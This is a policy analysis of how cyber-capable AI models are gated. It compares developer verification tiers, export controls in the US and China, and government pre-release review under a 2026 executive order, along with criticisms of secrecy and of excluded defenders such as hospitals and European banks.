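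The contract covers what the model can't detect, such as whether the customer has permission to attack a given server. Under the terms for organisations, OpenAI allows only legitimate, defensive and authorised work by the customer's own staff. Customers may not share or sell access and must report suspected misuse at once. False information on the application is a material breach. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and a customer that breaks the terms must cover resulting third-party claims, without the usual limits on its liability. Government users may not use the programme for offensive operations.

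These terms should worry a bank or a security firm, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but they will hardly deter a criminal using someone else's passport. OpenAI concedes in its application form that the measures won't prevent all misuse, which is partly why safeguards remain at every tier.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program started as a free scheme with one level of access, which relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include the more capable Mythos models. The current terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

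| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploits and other offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
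| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher can therefore use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, which was impossible under Glasswing because only listed organisations had access. Glasswing's own members moved into the Specialized tier. At every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose, though an attacker can leave the purpose out.

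Higher tiers require more evidence. Individuals applying for Defense Access show a photo identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs a credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a redacted report or client reference. Companies must also attest that they run background checks, control staff devices and use phishing-resistant logins. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain which tasks Red Team Access would not allow.

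Anthropic reviews every new application for its top tier, Specialized, with the US government, so that tier is partly a form of state control. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also lists grounds for refusal that have little to do with the applicant's honesty. One is the legal environment, including the risk that a government could compel a company to hand over its access. Another is that the company mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest security firm may therefore be unable to qualify because of the country it is in, however good its evidence.

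### Banks and cloud providers

Banks have a much longer record of checking customers. Since 2003, US banks have had to collect each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. They also have to watch accounts and report suspicious activity. The results look poor if the aim is to catch criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seize around 0.2% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system. That figure doesn't include crime the checks deterred, which nobody can count.

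TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 shows how such a system can fail after the identity check. According to the US Justice Department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years. One money launderer moved more than $470 million through the bank, largely by depositing cash into accounts in other people's names, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. A verified customer can act for someone else, and staff meant to catch this can be bribed. An approved user of a cyber-capable model could likewise let other people use their access.

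A model's host has one advantage over a bank, because it can read its users' requests, while a bank sees mostly amounts and names. But an exploit works just as well after the user copies it to another computer, where the host can't see how it is used. Banks' experience suggests that identity checks achieve little without monitoring, and both AI companies combine the two.

The US government has also tried to extend customer checks to cloud computing. Attackers often rent American servers under false names to hide where they are working from, and in January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules on identifying foreign customers. The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would have required cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of their contact details, payments and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to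 report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, a duty based on an order by President Biden. They would have needed some information about every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reporting duty. Trump's own 2021 order remained in effect. The proposed rule targeted rented computers rather than hosted models, and would not have required providers to ask about an AI user's purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their stricter checks voluntarily, so either company can loosen them, and competitors don't have to adopt them.

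### Privacy, cost and independent researchers

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without their filters. The models do keep some filters, but the surveillance is real. Anthropic's data retention still applies by default, and people may review what its automated systems flag. A penetration tester's requests can contain details of a client's unrepaired flaws, which makes the stored records worth stealing. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. It makes no such offer to individuals. The trade is probably still worth making for them if the alternative is a model that refuses the work, but their clients may disagree.

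Verification takes little effort at the bottom tier. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the security blogger van de Meer (2026) describes how Opus 5.5 stopped midway through a September session and handed over to the weaker Opus 4.8 because a classifier had flagged the work as cyber-related. He applied for verification the same day. The classifiers also process files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. At higher tiers, the burden falls hardest on small firms, since large companies usually already have certificates, managed devices and background checks.

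Independent researchers have the strongest complaint. Neither company lets them apply for the tier that allows exploit development, although an exploit is often the best way to prove that a flaw is serious. The companies can reasonably reply that a person working alone has no administrator to notice odd behaviour and no employer to hold responsible, and that a thief who takes over the account gets all of its access. But a testing firm can satisfy Anthropic's evidence requirement with one recent CVE credit, while an individual with twenty cannot apply. Requiring the same device controls from individuals as from firms, with a narrower set of permitted targets, would be fairer than excluding them.

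Rejected applicants also have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and the programme is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI has removed some individuals' Blue access because of a technical error in its verification process, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to game, but it also prevents applicants from testing the promise that the criteria are objective.

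People and organisations that fail the checks can still benefit through someone who passes. Anthropic lets approved security firms apply to use its models on customers' systems if the firm's own staff review the results and the customer never prompts the model. This helps a hospital that wants its network tested, but it is much less useful to a researcher whose job is to find the flaws.

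## The case for state export controls

A company that checks its customers may catch someone who lies about who they are, but it will struggle to catch a foreign intelligence service that uses a real engineer with a valid passport, employed by a registered firm that has done honest security work for years. Supporters of export controls therefore want the state to decide which countries and organisations may receive the most dangerous technology, and to enforce those decisions with criminal law.

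Supporters of state export controls start from the premise that the most dangerous users are foreign governments, which can pay for long campaigns against power grids or military networks and keep the zero-days they find. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave a similar reason in November 2026 for new limits on access to advanced chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that rivals could use the computing power for "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", among other things. Anthropic had already reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded.

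A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar argument in October, saying that AI tools for writing malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. In the same interview, published by CCTV News as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson said that non-state groups with such tools could threaten humanity's common security.

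The second premise is that companies know too little about their customers and gain too much from serving them. A developer sees an applicant's documents and requests, while a government may know from intercepted messages or informants that the applicant works for a foreign army. In the US, the Commerce Department shares licence applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can object. Anthropic has in effect accepted that companies know too little, since it reviews new applications for its top tier with the government. A developer also loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away, and the customer may go to a less careful rival. A law that binds every domestic developer removes the worry about less careful rivals, at least domestic ones.

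Third, only a state can punish evasion severely. OpenAI can close an account and sue for damages, but under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks US export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in penalties. According to the US Justice Department, it had sold its tools to a blacklisted Chinese military university that was using another name. But the sales had ended about four years before the plea, and a fine can't bring back what the customer has already received. The threat of punishment works best on companies with money and staff in the US, and hardly deters a foreign spy who steals a model's weights.

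The claim about commercial motives is weaker than the claims about intelligence and penalties, because governments also have products to promote. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) supported China's new controls partly to keep core technologies from leaving the country. Officials seeking a trade advantage may restrict a harmless model that rivals want, or approve a risky one that sells well.

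Export controls restrict access based on people's country or employer rather than what they intend to do. They do little to stop a criminal who lives in the same country as the developer, and they can shut out a hospital abroad that only wants to repair its own network.

### How US export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern American exports of commercial goods, software and technology that also have military or other sensitive uses. An American developer that wants to copy a model's weights to a data centre in Brazil has to work through several questions before it can send the file.

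The first question is whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply. They cover items in the US, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology. The last category gives the US unusual reach because it can include chips made in Taiwan with American tools.

The developer then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character classification number, such as 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment (A) or software (D). The entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and a chart shows which reasons require a licence for which countries. An item that falls under the EAR but fits no entry gets the label EAR99, and exporters can send it to most places without a licence.

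Even when an item isn't on the control list, or its destination looks harmless, the developer has to consider who will use it and for what. End-use rules require a licence for purposes such as weapons of mass destruction and, in some countries, military intelligence. End-user rules apply to named organisations, many of them on a blacklist called the Entity List. These duties often depend on what the exporter knows, and the EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. An exporter who deliberately avoids asking who owns a customer can therefore break the law.

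If the answers so far show that the export needs a licence, the developer may be able to skip the application by meeting the conditions of a licence exception. One exception covers many temporary exports, such as a laptop an employee takes on a business trip. Otherwise the developer applies to BIS, which can approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions.

If a developer shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California, the Export Administration Regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the US and people with asylum are exempt. Many researchers at AI companies are foreign citizens, so a new control on model technology could require licences for the people who built it.

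BIS can also act without changing the list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for particular items, destinations or customers because of the risk of misuse. The requirement takes effect at once and binds only the recipient. In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, six weeks before it published a rule for the whole industry. The 2018 law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public first, and from most ordinary court review of agency decisions.

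This speed helps when a model's hacking ability jumps from one release to the next. It also lets officials stop a company's product before outsiders have tested their reasons, while competitors can keep selling theirs. A later section examines the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

The biggest gap in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is the exclusion for published material. Technology or software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction generally falls outside the EAR, apart from a few cases such as some encryption software. So a developer might need a licence to send controlled weights privately to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post the same file publicly. The exclusion protects scientific exchange and free speech, and it spares officials from licensing what everyone already has. But it also makes the EAR weakest on public release, which cannot be reversed.

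### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US has put model weights on the control list only once. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). Most of it concerned chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sending these weights to any foreign country would require a licence, except for companies based in the US and 18 close allies. The rule also covered some weights that foreign developers trained on advanced American chips.

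A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training. A model that used a trillion weights and trained on 17 trillion tokens would come to about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the line. If a developer had 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take about 148 days.

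Developers can calculate this number before training starts, so they know early whether they will need a licence. But it is a poor measure of hacking ability. The threshold would cover a model trained mainly to predict the weather, but not a smaller model that had learned to write exploits through distillation. Officials could instead set the threshold by testing what a model can do, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" rating. That would track the danger better, but someone would have to run and check the tests before each export, and developers would learn whether they needed a licence only after paying for training.

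The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because requiring a licence would have done little to restrict people who could download a better model. This was sensible, but it meant that BIS would have had little left to license if open-weight developers had caught up with closed ones.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. BIS formally did so in November 2026. Because the rule was never enforced, it provides no evidence on whether licensing weights would have kept them from foreign states. BIS argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections were mainly to the limits on chips, and they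 don't show that controlling weights was a mistake.

### Renting chips from abroad

The rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a different control, which covers remote access to advanced AI chips. BIS already required a licence to send these chips to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Those companies could still rent the chips over the internet from a data centre in a third country. According to BIS, the new rule brings the limits on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

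BIS released the rule on 15 November, to take effect on publication, which was scheduled for 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to one of those companies, directly or through others. A data centre that takes on such a customer after the sale must get a licence itself, and one that already had such a customer has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue supplying it. BIS decides each application case by case, and exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

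Data centres and chip exporters also have to investigate who owns their customers, whether directly or through other companies. The rule adds a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. US-based companies are exempt from needing this licence if they meet reporting requirements. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions, which no AI company could impose.

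These measures regulate the use of chips. The new rule does not put any model on the control list, and the rescission removed the one entry that covered weights. This matters because training a cyber-capable model takes enormous computing power, while using one takes little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run through AISI's simulated company network cost $168, which buys far less computing than a developer needs for training. If the rule works, it may delay when a Chinese developer has an equal model, and so lengthen defenders' head start. It does much less against a foreign agency that gets an account with an American developer or downloads open weights and runs them on a modest number of chips.

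### China's Announcement No. 48

China has taken the more direct route of listing AI technology itself. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to their export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026), lists AI items covering large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing.

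The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they need a licence to export. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, where mutating presumably means rewriting a program so that security software no longer recognises it. It would restrict technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Anthropic made a similar distinction with Fable 5.1 between finding flaws and exploiting them. Working exploits are hard to place in either Chinese category, since defenders need them too.

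According to Global Times, the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. These bans would protect Chinese secrets as much as they would protect people from hackers. The ministry's spokesperson said most of the proposed entries have specific technical thresholds, and companies could still export the great majority of AI technology freely.

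For large models, the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad would come under the controls. It could get an automatic licence if it used its own overseas cloud, where officials consider the risk easier to manage. The controls would not cover a company that let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a way for other programs to send requests). They would also exclude lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

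Export rules that leave out hosted access could still keep the technology in China, because the weights stay on the company's servers. They would do less to stop attacks, since an attacker needs only the model's answers. The Chinese provider could monitor requests and close accounts, as American providers do, but the rules would not require it to.

The draft treats open-weight models even more generously. It doesn't cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. CCTV News reports that companies would get automatic licences for new open releases almost as soon as they filed. China's government wants its developers' open models to spread, and the spokesperson presented this as support for international cooperation. But AISI found one Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable to Claude Mythos 5. Unless officials decided that a similar model itself counted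 as prohibited malicious-code technology, its developer could probably publish the weights with little delay under the draft. The government would then control a private sale to one foreign company more tightly than a release to everyone.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links Beijing's proposal to competition with Washington, while the ministry denies that it targets any country. The details fit both accounts. The package includes solar-panel manufacturing, which a government worried only about hacking would have little reason to cover, but its separate ban on malicious code suggests that trade is not the only concern.

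The ministries published the additions to the catalogue as a draft, open to public comment until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The ban on malicious-code technology and the licence requirement for vulnerability discovery do not bind anyone until the ministries adopt the revised catalogue and it takes effect.

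One part, which has applied since 16 October, requires a company to register with MOFCOM any export of technology in the draft before making it, including exports it had begun but not completed. Exports include selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of its owner to a foreign party. The company itself decides whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient's details, the destination, the intended use and the expected value.

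The first registrations followed quickly. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. Officials can use registration to learn which foreign company is licensing a model and for what purpose, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot list everyone who will download them.

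## The case for government review before release

An American developer can obey every export rule and still sell an untested model to anyone in the United States. Supporters of government review want officials to test the most capable models before release and help choose who gets them first, at home and abroad.

Supporters of government review favour two arrangements. In a voluntary review, the developer gives officials the model at their request and can still release it whatever they find. In a licensing system, a statute sets a standard, forbids release until the model meets it, and lets the developer appeal. President Trump chose voluntary review in June 2026. Eight days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a statute, which several legal scholars also favour.

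### What an official test could add

Developers mostly evaluate their own models. OpenAI decides whether a model reaches its "Critical" level of cyber risk, and it earns more if it can release the model sooner. Outside testers such as Irregular can try a closed model before release only if the developer gives them access.

An intelligence agency also knows things that a company does not. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and helps protect American military ones, knows of attack methods and weak points that it could never describe in a public test but can use in a secret one. If several developers submit their models, it can also judge whether a new one adds anything to what attackers could already get. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this kind of testing may help agencies spot weaknesses and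 routes to abuse earlier.

Officials may also choose different first users than a developer would. Developers have commercial reasons to start with large customers, but a government has reason to include organisations that will never bring in much revenue. Trump's order directed the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate.

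However, each day that officials keep a new model to themselves for review takes a day from the head start that defenders outside the government would have before attackers get an equal model. If rivals catch up within 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic expected in June, a 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that head start. An early draft of Trump's order asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the full 90 days would have used up between a quarter and a half.

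The loss is smaller if agencies spend the review finding flaws and reporting them to software makers. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, and it can no longer rely on a flaw once the software maker fixes it. The order's section on model review doesn't require agencies to report the flaws they find.

### Executive Order 14409

Some developers were already sharing models with the government when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google and Microsoft agreed to give access in May 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a common process.

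A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides whether the model exceeds the threshold after consulting other officials. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

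*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes the partner stage as a narrower release instead of an immediate public one. So the 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last.

The order also says that its section on model review does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials could still block a model under other laws, including export controls, because another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A third clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer can't sue under the order if officials keep its model for too long, and neither can a hospital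 that they leave off the partner list.

The Congressional Research Service points out that under a voluntary system, major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models on federal computers would give attackers another target.

### The unpublished framework

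The White House finished the framework in early August and went over it with selected companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The White House declined to comment. The framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and it remained so on 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so the framework evidently allows some foreign testing.

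Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review would apply only to closed models. The exemption for open models is the main known limit of the review.

Exempting open-weight models from review is odd on security grounds, because an open-weight release is the only kind that nobody can reverse. A reasonable defence is that officials would learn little from testing these models. Open-weight models have lagged some months behind closed ones, so American reviewers would usually have seen the same capability in a closed model first. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models and would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But this doesn't make it safe to publish the weights of a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

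### Did OpenAI need permission to release GPT-5.6?

The first public test of the new approach came before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to about 20 partners, a change its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that officials asked for a limited preview after the company showed them the model's capabilities and its release plans. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. But it objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

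Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the partners as government-approved. TechSpot calls the request a "directive", and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) describes the model as waiting for government approval.

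This was formally a request, since the order gave officials no power to stop the launch, and the benchmark for deciding whether GPT-5.6 was a covered model wasn't due until 1 August. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used an export control to force two Anthropic models offline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this was an implicit threat to every other developer. That seems right. A company that expects a short delay if it agrees, and might lose its product if it refuses, will usually agree whether or not it thinks the model is dangerous. OpenAI's tests had put GPT-5.6 Sol below the "Critical" level.

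In the spring, before the order, the White House objected to wider access to Mythos Preview. The objection did not limit access for long, since Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on the day Trump signed the order.

We can't learn much from either case about whether review makes anyone safer. Officials have not published what they learned from GPT-5.6 in those 13 days, or whether the partners used the time to fix anything. But the episode shows that a delay can be short and that officials can obtain one without a licensing law.

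### Secret rules and favoured companies

The critics come from both left and right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day GPT-5.6 went to its first partners, calls the system a de facto preapproval regime in which nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. The administration had apparently not decided which safeguards would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

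The secrecy is easiest to defend for the NSA's benchmark. If the agency published it, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and foreign spies could learn which attacks the agency worries about most. The order also lets officials share their assessments with developers. But the White House could keep the benchmark secret and still publish the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners and the general kinds of ability that make a model covered, just as an examination board can keep its questions secret and still publish the syllabus and the appeals procedure.

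The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models in secure facilities. Officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they have little reason to favour one. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department gives them contracts, but they could still catch a technical error.

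Critics worry more about partners being chosen in secret, because early access is valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place on the list as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the order a step in the right direction but says it gives the executive "a great deal of discretion" and warns that officials could use it against companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, adds that an administration that can keep a developer from earning revenue can demand concessions, including on what a model may output.

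The left-leaning Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democratic National Committee. The Center accepts that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But under secret rules, outsiders couldn't tell a legitimate refusal from a political one.

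The charge that the framework favours large, established developers also has some force. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wanted the text published. A supporter could answer that the review delays the biggest companies' products and spares open models. The order also allows any developer to ask whether its model is covered. These points answer the complaint about the burden of review, but a new company building a closed model still can't plan its launch around rules it hasn't seen.

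### A licence with standards and appeal

A statute could fix much of this by making the rules public and letting a court check how officials apply them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before entering service. He had previously preferred laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices and tests, because a stricter law written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Because of Mythos Preview, he now considers the cyber danger clear enough for binding rules.

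Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) turns the essay's proposal into terms for a law. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the framework's penalties. The table compares the framework with Trump's order.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Anthropic's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability; reportedly only closed models | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
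| Risks tested | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three |
| Who judges the model | The NSA's director | The government, using tests by an agency or by private bodies that it authorises and inspects |
| If the risk is unacceptable | No power to stop release | Power to block or reverse release |
| Penalties | None | Fines linked to global revenue, rising with repeated violations |

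The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, but the financial test exempts small developers, so a small company that cheaply trained a dangerous model would escape review. Anthropic accepts that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might eventually make sense.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that rivals would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The accusation is weaker because small developers are exempt, but it becomes stronger when a growing company crosses the threshold and has to pass tests that its larger competitors already have staff to handle.

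OpenAI has proposed a system in which the evaluator cannot block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The two companies therefore disagree about who should decide when a tester thinks a model is too dangerous and its developer does not. The developer is a poor choice if the harm falls mainly on other people, as it does when criminals use a model to attack a hospital. But a government that can refuse a release can also abuse this power. Amodei wants it limited to the four listed risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

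The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require officials to disclose the restriction and allow the developer to challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the restriction. The Center wants these protections to apply to restrictions on open-weight models too.

The US Constitution may require a government review law to include some safeguards. Legal scholars who have examined approval schemes think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms as speech, but not its weights. Even if courts protected more than that, they would probably allow a properly designed approval system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required officials who review speech before publication to decide quickly and let a court rule promptly. A licensing law that followed *Freedman*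 would set a short deadline for review, which would also protect defenders' head start over attackers.

The best argument for starting with a voluntary review is speed. Trump's agencies had a framework about two months after his order, while Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. A voluntary review could serve as a stopgap while Congress writes a law. But its secrecy makes it a poor trial, because legislators can't learn much from a process whose rules and results they can't see.

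### The September accord and the AI task force

So far the administration has moved towards self-regulation. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan that relies on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

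On 15 October 2026 the White House's AI task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for advising on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers that will cover cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models.

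The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month, and to set minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore release its next model before its auditor has reported. The auditors will also work for the developers, so they are no substitute for a government test.

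## The case for general access

Many security researchers, open-source developers and foreign institutions object when companies or governments limit access to AI models that can hack. They argue that defenders are too numerous and scattered for any list of approved users to cover, that attackers have other tools, and that whoever controls access gains power over rivals and allies.

General access can mean that a developer offers a hosted model to everyone with the same safeguards, or that it publishes the model's weights. A developer can later restrict access to a hosted model but can't recall published weights, so a good argument for opening a hosted model to everyone may not be enough to justify publishing its weights.

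### Who the lists left out

Project Glasswing's launch partners in April 2026 included no hospital. In Becker's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil, digital chief of Baptist Health South Florida, complained that healthcare "appears absent from the partner list". Hospitals update their software slowly because it has to keep running, and some older programs will never get another patch. Their thin margins also make advanced security tools hard to afford.

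European banks had to wait while some large American banks tested Mythos Preview. On 21 April Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give them access soon. The same day Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). Four weeks later Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that they still had no access.

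The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, Anthropic proposed giving it access in late May, but the two sides spent months negotiating the terms, and the US export order of June interrupted the talks. Even after the US lifted that order on 30 June, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. A week later, the European Central Bank asked large euro-area banks for their plans to deal with Mythos-class models, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* reports. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber.

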